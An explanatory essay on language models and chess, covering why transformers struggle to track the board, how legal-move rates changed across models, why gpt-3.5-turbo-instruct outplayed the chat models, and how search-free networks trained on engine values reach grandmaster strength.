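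### What one pass through the network can do

A transformer, the network design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token it predicts. Each layer's computation for a token can use the previous layer's output for that token and earlier ones.

Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers, has too few to follow a whole game of Othello as a person does, by taking the finished board after each move and applying the next move to it. With that method, if the board after move 11 were ready at layer 5, the board after move 12 couldn't be ready before layer 6, nor the board after move 13 before layer 7. Nanda and colleagues point out that a 60-move game would need 60 layers.

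The network therefore has to work on all the moves at once. In chess this is often manageable. To find out what stands on c6, it can look up the latest move that ended there and check whether anything has left since. Othello is harder, because whether a move flips a disc depends on earlier flips. A network can sometimes combine moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which covers 64 moves in six rounds ($2^6 = 64$). But the effect of a block of Othello moves depends on the board at its start, so a summary of the block would have to cover a vast number of cases. A commenter on the "bag of heuristics" report suggested that rough local rules, corrected in later layers, may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do.

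Despite these limits, a single pass can do more than track the pieces. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a top chess engine, represents good future moves internally and relies on them in some positions. But Leela receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to use layers to reconstruct it from the moves.

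A model can get around the limit on depth by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and the next pass starts again from the first layer with that token available. A model can write "bishop takes c6, so the black knight is gone" and use that result when it works out the next move. Eighty half-moves then take eighty short updates, however few layers the model has. But a mistake also stays in the text. If each update is 99.9% reliable, the board has a $0.999^{80}$, or about 92%, chance of still being right after 80 updates.

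### Legal moves by late 2026

A public chess rating list for language models records how often each model's first attempt at a move is legal. If $p$ is that rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves is $1 - p^{40}$, shown in the last column below.

| Model and release date | Games | Legal first attempts | Chance of an illegal attempt in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
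| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | 299 | 47.8% | almost 100% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 204 | 86.9% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without written reasoning (August 2025) | 54 | 91.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning (February 2026) | 18 | 99.7% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning (September 2026) | 61 | 99.5% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning (November 2026) | 11 | 98.2% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning (November 2026) | 13 | 99.8% | 8% |

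If 90% of a model's moves are legal, it has a 98.5% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in 40. The last column is only a rough guide, because real errors probably cluster in long games and strange positions.

Written reasoning usually helps models make legal moves. Without it, 91.2% of GPT-5's first attempts were legal, compared with 100.0% over 22 games at the medium setting. GPT-5.1 went from 96.1% without it to 99.7% at the high setting. More reasoning doesn't always help further, as GPT-5.5 went from 93.1% with none to 98.0% with a little and 96.8% with the most. Written reasoning is also not always necessary, since GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI text predictor from 2023 that does none, managed 99.6% over 118 games.

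Another benchmark, *ChessBench* (2026), multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move to get a "coherence" score. According to a summary of its results that Anthropic's Claude wrote for a York University website in July 2026, GPT-5.4 came first with 0.915 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810. A model that made legal moves 99.5% of the time in 40-move games would score about the same as Gemini, so Gemini's score agrees well with the rating list.

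The same summary reports that Claude Opus went from 8% legal moves to 73% when it received a list of the legal ones. The 8% is hard to reconcile with the rating list, where every version of Claude Opus is above 85%, so the conditions must have been very different. With a list of legal moves, the model doesn't have to track the pieces or apply the rules to find a legal move, so the improvement can't show which of the two caused the illegal moves.

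### How much weak play remains when the model has the board

Language models can make illegal moves even when they are given the position. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 puzzles, with a short text description of the whole board for each one. Claude 3 Opus answered with an illegal move in 46.4% of the puzzles and solved only 7.2%. It didn't have to work out the position from earlier moves, but it still had to decode the description and determine which moves were legal.

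GPT-4o did much better, solving 50.1% of the puzzles and making illegal moves in 12.7%. It chose a legal but wrong move in the other 37% or so, which is roughly three-quarters of its failures.

Losing track of the pieces or breaking the rules explains why so many games by the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 ended early, but it leaves much of their bad play unexplained. Legality explains even less among the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, both at high reasoning, each make a legal move on the first attempt 99.7% of the time, but their ratings on the public list are more than 1,100 points apart. In the *ChessBench* results, GPT-5.4 has the best coherence score but plays less well than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

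Some of the remaining weakness may come from what the model is trained to predict. Karvonen found that the small chess network also estimated how strong the players were. A linear probe on its activations could distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from those by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. When games began with 20 random moves, the network won only 16.7% of them against the weakest level of Stockfish. Karvonen suggests that the random opening led the network to estimate that the players were weak and to predict weak moves. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activations, with no further information about the board, raised its win rate to 43.2%.

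## The text predictor that played chess, and the chat models that could not (2023 to 2024)

In the summer of 2023, people who wanted to play chess against a language model mostly used ChatGPT, which played badly. Slatton (2023) had hoped to build a bot rated about 1000 Elo by describing the board to GPT-4 and asking it to reason in steps. The bot lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. On 18 September, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton gave it the PGN header of a grandmaster game, followed by the moves so far, and had it write the next move. It beat Stockfish at a level Slatton estimated at 1700 Elo and lost more narrowly at the next level, about 2000.

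Nobody had designed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a chess program. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to Lichess as a bot, and it made a few thousand moves without an illegal one. It also beat Carlini, a casual player who could not finish a game against GPT-4 because of its illegal moves. It is still only partly clear why an apparently older and smaller model could do this when GPT-4 couldn't, because OpenAI hasn't published gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's training data.

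### How well it played

Karvonen followed Slatton with a larger test of 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. Of the model's roughly 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal, and the longest game went on for 147 moves. Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, then collected 878 games by four OpenAI models on a budget of $100. These are the results against Stockfish at various strengths, with an illegal move counted as a loss:

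| Model | Games | Games with an illegal move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (continues text) | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-4 (chat) | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | 30 | 93% | none |
| text-davinci-003 (continues text, older) | 52 | 98% | none |

The 16% overstates how often the model broke the rules of chess. In 53 of the 70 games, it wrote "1-0" or the start of it, which is how a record shows that White has won. The model was playing Black in all but one of the cases where it wrote "1-0", so in effect it resigned. Acher checked 48 of these positions with Stockfish and found that 44 were clearly lost. Other failures were half-written pawn promotions, such as "gxh8=" without the letter for the new piece, and the opening bracket of a comment. Only 1.4% of the games contained a move that broke the rules.

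Most of these games used a temperature of 0, which means the model always picked its most probable continuation. At higher temperatures it picks others more often. Its rating was 1742 at 0 and 1519 at 0.8. Acher estimated its rating at 1750, plus or minus 50, which is the level of a decent club player. The public rating list mentioned earlier puts it at 1643 on Lichess's scale, still the best of any model that doesn't reason in writing. Lichess ratings at this level run well above FIDE's, so this estimate is noticeably lower than Acher's.

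GPT-4's rating of 1305 overstates its strength. The method starts from the average rating of the opponents and adjusts it according to the score, and GPT-4 scored 4.5 points in 94 games. A player who lost every game to the same opponents would still have been rated roughly 1000. On the public list, GPT-4 has a rating of 6, while a player that moves at random has 400.

GPT-4 still played better than random. In Acher's tests against an opponent that chose its moves at random, it won 58 of the 59 games it finished legally and drew the other. But it made an illegal move in another 26 games, and counting those as losses lowered its score to 69%. GPT-3.5-turbo won all six games it finished and forfeited 17.

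### Was there a chess engine behind it?

Some people suspected that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine. Its mistakes make this hard to believe, because an engine doesn't leave a promotion unfinished or start writing a comment instead of a move. When one of Carlini's colleagues castled kingside, written "O-O", the model continued that text with "-O" instead of making its own move, which changed the colleague's move to "O-O-O", castling queenside.

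The model's moves also suggest that it was imitating people rather than running a chess engine. Carlini tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, and the model brought out its own king in reply. That is one of the worst replies available, but people play it as a joke. An engine set to a low level also plays bad moves, but nothing in its design would favor this one.

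Karvonen then showed that a hidden engine wasn't needed. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier account of the chess network described in the previous section, reports that a version with 50 million adjustable numbers reached about 1300 Elo after a day of training on game records and 1500 after a few more days. GPT-3, from 2020, was 3,500 times as large. Outsiders can't prove that a company's server does nothing unusual, but nothing about the model's play requires a hidden engine.

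### Chess games in the training data

Acher gave text-davinci-003 the same kind of unfinished game record as the later model, but it failed, managing an average of 12 moves per game. The ability to continue text is therefore not enough to play chess, and something in the later model's training must have made the difference.

The natural explanation to consider first is more or better chess data. In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper on supervising strong models with weaker ones, OpenAI states that GPT-4's pretraining data contained chess games in PGN. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, highlights the next sentence, where OpenAI adds that it included only games by players rated 1800 or higher. Such a filter matters to a model that copies, because it removes most of the weak moves that the model would otherwise learn to predict.

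However, the statement covers GPT-4 and related models, and the paper expressly excludes GPT-3.5 from that family, so applying it to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a guess. An experiment on davinci-002 and babbage-002, two other OpenAI text predictors, gives that guess some support. If a model starts from an empty page and samples at temperature 1, the documents it generates should roughly reflect the mix in its training data. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that chess games made up 4% of the documents from davinci-002 and 1% of those from babbage-002. Four percent of documents is a lot for one board game, though chess records are short, so their share of the total text would be smaller. OpenAI may also have added some of them in a later stage of training.

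Someone replying to Slatton suggested that OpenAI's motive may have been to improve its score on a chess test, which had been added to the company's public collection of evaluations six months earlier. This is speculation, and it wouldn't explain why GPT-4 didn't benefit.

The quality of the games seems to matter as well as the number. Karvonen found that a small network trained entirely on Stockfish's games played 100 to 200 points better than one trained on human games. The tests were against Stockfish, which probably helped the network trained on its games.

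Chess data can't explain the difference between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-4, though. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's training data included many strong games. Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI, had put GPT-4's strength at around 1800, and Slatton came to believe that this figure applied to the model before chat training. OpenAI published no measurements to support it.

### Chat format and chat training

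In a chat window, chess moves usually arrive as separate messages with speaker labels. Few chess records in pretraining data look like that. Acher gave GPT-4 the moves in this format, after telling it that it was a top grandmaster, because chat models tended to respond to a plain PGN file with explanations. The comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct therefore changes both the model and the prompt. Acher calls the comparison the first solid evidence that chat training makes a model worse at chess, but the prompt could account for some or all of the difference.

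Others got better play from the same chat models by sending the whole list of moves each time. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, written shortly before gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct appeared, reports that a well-prompted ChatGPT played at about 1000 Elo for 20 to 30 moves before breaking down. In another trial, ChatGPT reached 1402 on Chess.com over 19 games. These tests are small, but their results are hard to reconcile with the 28 forfeits in 30 games that Acher recorded for gpt-3.5-turbo.

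During the winter of 2023 to 2024, researchers examined the effect more closely by stopping several thousand recorded games at random points and asking gpt-3.5-turbo for the next move. About 5% of its moves were illegal with the best prompt, and a little over 25% with the worst. Repeating the instruction after the moves greatly improved the results, while adding a few sample moves to the instructions made them much worse.

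The researchers then trained copies of the model further on good moves, each with a different prompt format. The copies that received the game as one block of moves played very similarly. Those that received it as alternating messages stayed clearly worse, although they had trained on the same chess. None became as reliable as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves only 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

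In positions where all the versions made legal moves, the best-prompted chat model chose moves about as good as those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This comparison favours easy positions, because in hard ones at least one version tended to make an illegal move. Still, it suggests that chat training left much of the model's ability to choose a move intact and mostly made that ability harder to elicit.

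In November 2024 a blogger who writes as Dynomight brought the puzzle back to public attention. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes the first experiment, in which Dynomight gave 13 models the same query and played them against Stockfish at its lowest setting. The models ranged from a small Llama (Meta's open series) to OpenAI's, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. The OpenAI models had up to ten tries at a legal move, and if all of them failed the software played a random legal one, so forfeits can't account for those models' losses.

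The other makers' models in this test included some without chat training, and they lost as well. A lack of chess data could explain this, but the prompt may have made them play worse. A commenter on *Rauno's Shortform*, a forum thread, objected that Dynomight had given these models instructions, when the usual way to test a text predictor is to give it a text to complete. The open models also played much worse if the move list ended in a space. Models of this kind normally treat a space as the beginning of the next token, so a trailing space rarely appears in their training data.

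A week later Dynomight had a partial explanation. Willison recounts that GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct after two changes to the prompt. Dynomight included three examples of a game so far with a valid next move, and had the model repeat the whole game before adding its move. Willison describes repeating the game as a way to help the model reconstruct the state of the board. It also puts a chat model back in the middle of a move record, the kind of text in which it learned to predict chess moves. Dynomight tried further training too, but Willison found the results from prompting more convincing.

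These results show that chat training does not simply erase what a model learned about chess. Post-training in general doesn't explain the chat models' weak play either, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had also been trained to follow instructions. Most likely, OpenAI's models were trained on a good deal of strong chess, and the chat format then hid much of the resulting skill. Chat training may also have done some lasting damage, since some illegal moves remained after further training.

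Without written reasoning, newer chat models still play much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. On the public list, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is rated 645 after 68 games with its reasoning switched off, about 1,000 points below that model. GPT-4.1 is rated 122 after 204 games, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is rated 103 after 20 games. It isn't known how much chess was in their training data, or how well they would play with Dynomight's prompts.

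### The move a player of this kind would make

The joke reply to the Bongcloud shows that a text predictor is trained to predict the move that would come next in a record like the one it is given. In published games between strong players, that is usually a good move. After a joke opening it is another joke move, and in a hopeless position it is resignation.

In the games the model lost, Slatton noticed that after blundering it could often predict the move Stockfish would use to punish the mistake. Predicting that reply one move earlier would have prevented the blunder, but predicting a player's move doesn't involve first checking the opponent's best reply.

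The header indicates what kind of game the model is continuing. Acher tested one without Magnus Carlsen's name, which many people believed was the reason the model played well, and the model's rating at temperature 0 hardly changed, from 1742 to 1752. Carlsen's name therefore wasn't needed, but the new header also described strong players, rated 2737 and 2612, so the test didn't show how the model would play as a beginner. In the tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model did markedly better when predicting moves in games between players rated above 1800 than in games between players rated below 1400.

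Earlier moves also carry information about the players. Carlini took positions from Lichess puzzles and used a program to construct a different legal game leading to each one. In these absurd games, players gave away queens for nothing. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after the absurd games as after the real ones. A chess engine would have done equally well after either, since the best move depends only on the board (apart from a few rules about castling and repetition).

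Carlini offers two explanations. The model may have predicted weak moves because the game looked like one between weak players, or the odd moves may have made it track the board less accurately. Karvonen's small network supports the first, since pushing its activations towards "high skill" made it win many of the games it had been losing after random openings. No one has run such a test on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and both explanations could be true.

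Maia is a chess program built only to imitate human players. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks, each on the Lichess games of players at a different rating level, from about 1100 to about 1900. Each network predicts the human move from the board position, without search. The networks matched about half of people's moves, compared with roughly 35 to 40% for Stockfish, and each did best on players rated near those it had trained on. Stockfish is a far stronger player than Maia but worse at predicting human moves, because people often don't play the best move.

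### Playing better than the people in the data

A copier isn't always limited to the level of the players it copies. Suppose that three players appear equally often in a model's training data, and that all of them reach the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favourite mistake:

| Player | Best move | Grabs a pawn | Attacks too early | Trades queens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
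| Ana | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Chloe | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A model that can't tell who is playing learns the bottom row. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it finds the best one 40% of the time, exactly like the players. But the best move is now the most common choice, although it wasn't the most common choice of any single player. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ takes advantage of this. It changes each probability $p(a)$ to

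$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $\tau = 0.5$ the formula squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the best move's probability becomes $0.16/(0.16 + 3 \times 0.04)$, or about 57%. At $\tau = 0.25$ it is 84%, and it approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero.

If all three players had grabbed the pawn 60% of the time, the average would be 60% for the pawn and 40% for the best move. At a temperature near zero, the model would then take the pawn every time and play worse than any of the players it learned from. Averaging cancels mistakes that vary between players, or from day to day for the same player, but it reinforces a mistake that most of them share.

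Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state the condition in general. Let $r(s,a)$ be the value of move $a$ in position $s$, let $p_i$ be the policy of player $i$, and let $a^*(s)$ be the move with the highest average probability. A perfect copy of the average at temperature near zero beats every player in the data if

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[r(s, a^*(s))\big] > \max_i \, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a p_i(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)\Big]$$

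The left side is the average value of the crowd's favourite move, and the right side is the average value of the best single player's moves. The comparison uses the same set of positions for all of them. At temperature 1 the copy can't beat the best player, because its expected result is the average of everyone's results.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks on Lichess games between players below a maximum rating. Networks trained with a maximum of 1000 or 1300 played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A network trained on games up to 1500 didn't play better than the players it learned from. The researchers attribute this to less variety in the data, which means fewer mistakes cancel out.

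The Maia networks show a similar pattern. On the public rating list, the network trained on players rated about 1100 is rated 1628, and the one trained on players rated about 1900 is rated 1816. The 800-point gap between the groups of players shrinks to fewer than 200 points between the networks. The list and the training data use different rating scales, so the exact differences between the networks' ratings and their players' ratings mean little, but a narrower gap makes sense. Weak players make many scattered errors, which disappear when a network picks the most common move, while strong players' good moves often depend on calculation that the network can't copy.

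Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also lost more than 200 rating points when Acher raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8, as one would expect if its less probable moves are mostly mistakes learned from human players. If OpenAI did train it on games by players rated 1800 and above, its rating of about 1750, even at the most favourable temperature, is near the bottom of the group it was copying.

### Remembering games and being able to play

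A model that has read millions of games could get through the opening by recall alone. It couldn't get much further, because the number of possible games grows so quickly that most are new within ten or fifteen moves. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's games against Stockfish lasted 50 moves on average, and the longest went to 174. Acher also had it take over after ten random moves, and it made an illegal move in only 2 of 73 games. (Most of these games were so lopsided by then that they gave no useful measure of its strength.)

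Carlini's puzzles came from real Lichess games, some of which may have been in the training data. The absurd alternative games almost certainly weren't. The model still solved about half as many puzzles when given those games instead, so a good part of its success must have come from something other than remembering the game. Its skill was uneven. It solved one puzzle rated 2600, where the right move appears to throw away the queen, but in another position it missed that it only had to push a pawn.

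Changing the starting position caused much more trouble than strange moves did. In Fischer Random chess, the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order but move as usual. When a user tried this with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model made an illegal move on its second turn, and the same thing happened with several other shuffles.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested this systematically on other models in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a short sequence of opening moves was legal. The swap makes "Nf3", one of the most common first moves in chess, impossible and makes "Ng3" legal. GPT-4 did well with the normal arrangement, but its accuracy fell towards chance after the swap. It still mostly identified where the swapped pieces started, so it had probably understood the change.

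The models had learned from game records that almost always begin with the same arrangement, so their training didn't force them to learn how a piece moves separately from where it usually stands. Models released years later had the same difficulty with Pleiss and colleagues' boards of scattered pieces.

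## Strong play without search, and the labels that made it possible (2024 onwards)

Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played about as well as a club player, but a transformer can play much better than that without calculating first. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that doesn't search through continuations, yet reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. The network has 270 million adjustable numbers, about one 650th as many as GPT-3. Its design is close to a language model's, but it learned from a kind of data that game text almost never includes.

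### A value for every legal move

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, started with 10 million human games from Lichess and kept one copy of each position, about 530 million. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second estimating how good the move was. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. The human players' moves mattered only because they determined which positions came up.

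Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns an advantage of $c$ centipawns into a winning chance in percent:

$$w = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An even position gives 50%, an extra pawn about 59%, and three extra pawns about 75%. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins. The network receives a position $s$ in FEN and a move $a$, and gives a probability for each bin $z$. Training reduces

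$$-\sum_{z} q(z) \log P_\theta(z \mid s, a)$$

where $q$ puts most of its weight on the bin that contains Stockfish's value and a little on the bins nearby, so that a near miss costs less than a wild guess. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that this smoothing helped the network match AlphaZero on puzzles, even though AlphaZero was searching.

The loss has the same form as the next-token loss, but the network predicts how good a move is rather than whether somebody played it. If a player blundered, the training data labels the move as a blunder.

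During a game, an ordinary program lists the legal moves, the network estimates the value of each, and the program plays the one with the highest average:

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_z z \, P_\theta(z \mid s, a)$$

That takes about thirty passes through the network per turn, one for each legal move. None of them works through the opponent's replies.

### One position in three kinds of data

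The beginner's trap from the first section shows how much these labels add. After 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4, White threatens to take on f7 with checkmate. Black has 28 legal moves, and 20 of them allow the mate. Suppose that an engine gave the other eight the values in this table:

| Black's move | What it does | Black's winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| g6 | Blocks the queen's path and attacks the queen | 53% |
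| Qe7 | Guards f7 | 51% |
| Qf6 | Guards f7 | 50% |
| Nh6 | Guards f7, but White's other bishop can soon attack the knight | 46% |
| d5 | Blocks the bishop's path but gives up a pawn | 38% |
| Ke7 | Gives the king a way out, into the open | 4% |
| Qg5 or Qh4 | Lets White take the queen for nothing | 3% |
| Any of the other 20, including Nf6 | Allows checkmate on the next move | 0% |

A move record contains only one of these 28 moves. If Black played 3...g6, the record doesn't show that 3...Nf6 would have lost at once or that 3...Qe7 was nearly as good. If Black was a beginner who played 3...Nf6, the record continues with 4. Qxf7#, and next-token training makes the model more likely to produce both moves after this opening.

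Tutorials commonly teach players to develop a piece with every move, if possible while attacking something. In this position that principle suggests 3...Nf6, which loses. Many beginners' guides cover this well-known trap, and their advice to defend f7 works here. But most middlegame positions have never occurred before, so no guide covers them.

The engine labels cover all 28 moves but include no reasons, so the network has to learn what the twenty zeros have in common with the help of hundreds of millions of other positions. Picking one move out of 28 conveys at most $\log_2 28$, or about 4.8 bits, while 28 labels with 128 possible values each convey up to $28 \times 7 = 196$ bits. The real figure for the labels is much lower because they are related to each other, as the twenty zeros show.

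### Values compared with best moves

Ruoss and colleagues also tested which kind of label works best, using a smaller network with 9 million adjustable numbers. One version learned the value of each move, as described above. A second learned the value of each position, and played the move that led to the worst position for its opponent. The third learned only which move Stockfish considered best. This is imitation learning, but it imitates a far stronger player than the people whose games language models read.

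The three versions then played each other. These are their ratings relative to the one that copied best moves:

| What the network learned | Same number of games | Same number of examples (40 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

The same games yield about 29 times as many move values as positions, which is why move values did so much better in the first comparison. With equal numbers of examples, move values and position values worked equally well, and both still beat copying the best move by about 250 points. A model seems to learn more from an example labeled with a value than from one labeled with only the best move.

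Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network trained to copy the best move played worse because its labels left out how good that move was and how close the alternatives came. They suspect that training it to copy probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap. The networks that learned values also run once for every legal move, while the copying network runs once per turn, so some of their advantage may come from extra computation during play.

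### How far the result applies to language models

There is good evidence that a transformer can hold grandmaster skill, but less that chatbots play badly because of what they read. The large network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, finding every move of each solution, although only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5%. Even the network with 9 million adjustable numbers had a rating of 2054 against other programs on Lichess, 300 points above gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

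The network also had an easier task than a chatbot. It received the board directly, so it didn't have to track the state, and it chose only from a list of legal moves. It needed that list because judging legal moves well is evidently a separate skill from knowing which moves are legal. When a network trained on move values could choose from all possible moves, its choice was legal at most 10.5% of the time, because its training had never included an illegal move. The network trained to copy best moves chose a legal one at least 99.5% of the time.

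The choice of positions mattered as well as the labels. When the researchers showed the network positions as often as they occur in real games, instead of giving each position equal weight, its puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. Raw game records repeat the same openings millions of times, so a language model that reads them unfiltered may have a similar problem. The small network's rating also dropped from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer Random chess. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), which used the same kind of label and added tree search, included nearly 20 million Fischer Random games in its training data.

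The labels also counted any forced checkmate as 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the network's values did not favor the faster one. The network could switch between winning plans without completing any. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five were almost certain to win. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from an engine in games that were already won.

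That rating also applies only to games against people. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was about 600 points lower, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. The network learned much of what Stockfish's search finds, but in the researchers' own tournament it was still about 400 points weaker than Stockfish, which had the same short thinking time as when it produced the labels.

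### Why a finished plan can be a poor lesson

Some game text goes beyond single moves. Puzzle books print whole solutions, and annotators write out the lines that justify a move. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a path-finding problem much simpler than chess to give a reason to doubt that a model would learn planning by learning to predict such text.

The problem uses a graph, which is a set of numbered points joined by arrows. Several separate paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write out the path that reaches a given goal. Here is a small example with two paths:

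```
Arrows, in random order: 5→1  3→9  7→3  1→8  9→4  7→5
Start: 7    Goal: 8
Answer: 7 5 1 8
```

Only the first step is difficult, because every point after it has a single arrow leading out. From 7 the path could go to 3 or 5, and nothing about those two numbers shows which is right. Working backwards from the goal is easy, because only one arrow leads to 8 and only one leads to 1.

In next-token training, the model is always given the correct beginning of the answer. When it predicts the 1, it already has "7 5", so it only needs to find the arrow that starts at 5. The same trick works for the 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language. Once the model has learned the trick, the later steps teach it nothing more about planning, so it has to learn the whole backward method from the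 first step alone. If the method takes $l$ operations, each chosen from $|C|$ candidates, there are $|C|^l$ possible combinations. A combination with one wrong operation usually gives a wrong answer, so training doesn't reward getting close.

The experiments matched this account. After training on 200,000 graphs, each model did about as well as one that picks a path at random:

| Model | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
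|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 49.8% | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Mamba (a different network design) | 48.5% | 20.2% | 9.3% |

When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path correctly to its end, even if it led to the wrong place. When the models were trained to write the answer backwards from the goal, they solved at least 98% of these graphs. The networks were therefore capable of the task, but training on answers written forwards kept them from learning the method.

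This failure starts at the first step, which the model never learns to choose, whereas the errors that Ross and Bagnell described accumulate step by step. Checking the model's work afterwards wouldn't help.

Chess combinations work similarly. Once a player has sacrificed a queen, the opponent's capture and the moves that follow may be fairly easy to predict, and only the sacrifice requires seeing the whole line in advance. Slatton observed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could often predict how Stockfish would punish its blunders, but only after making them, which fits this pattern. Stockfish's labels avoid this difficulty because the value they assign to the sacrifice already reflects a search of the moves after it.

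### Replies to the path-finding result

Other researchers soon showed that the failure is less general than it looks. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got small transformers to learn the task through several minor changes, most of which kept ordinary next-token training. These included hiding or replacing parts of the answer during training, using paths of different lengths, and setting the goal partway along a path.

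Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they let the model practise shorter versions of the problem. If the goal is two steps away, the model has to trace back only two arrows, and can then build up to longer paths. The original task never includes such cases, because every path has the same length and the answer so far is always visible. But none of the changes worked well on larger graphs.

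This objection matters for chess, because game records and puzzle books contain mates in one, two, three and more moves, so a model trained on them does get the shorter versions. Karvonen's small network also learned to play reasonably well from game records alone, so predicting finished games teaches something about choosing moves.

Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks to predict several tokens at once. On graphs with two paths, accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training, however much data they used, but rose to 100% when the network predicted one extra token. Their analysis of a very small network suggests that the extra prediction directly trains one layer to attend to the goal, so the next layer can then find the node that leads to it.

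The benefit varied widely on other problems. Predicting seven tokens at once raised the share of logic puzzles solved from 10.4% to 87.5%, but in Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to reach a target number, the share rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Huang and colleagues also tried trees that branch at every step, where the Clever Hans cheat doesn't work. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction began to learn these, though this usually took more data or a larger network.

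It also matters whether the model has memorised the graph or reads it for the first time in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), each network memorised one large graph during training. Ordinary next-token training then worked on graphs with up to 50,000 points, in some cases almost perfectly. A model can likewise memorise well-known chess openings, but a new middlegame position is closer to a graph it first sees in the prompt.

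Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they didn't test very large models and that the failure may not extend to ordinary text. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also found that two reasoning models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro, succeed at related planning problems, often by writing out intermediate steps. The path-finding work therefore shows that reading a correct plan from beginning to end can be a very inefficient way to learn how to choose its first step, but not that a text predictor can't learn to plan.

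### Joining a chess network to a language model

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a system designed to give a language model the knowledge in engine values and have it explain its moves. Queen connects a network from Leela Chess Zero, which plays extremely well without searching, to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training. New layers between the two let the language model use Leela's activations whenever it writes a token.

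At first the language model couldn't interpret those activations. The researchers kept both networks fixed and trained the new layers on questions whose answers a program could check. Early questions were about which piece stands on a square and which moves it can make, and later ones were about the same things up to eight moves ahead. After this training, the system correctly answered 99.97% of questions about where the pieces currently stood and 96.07% of questions about moves and attacks in future positions.

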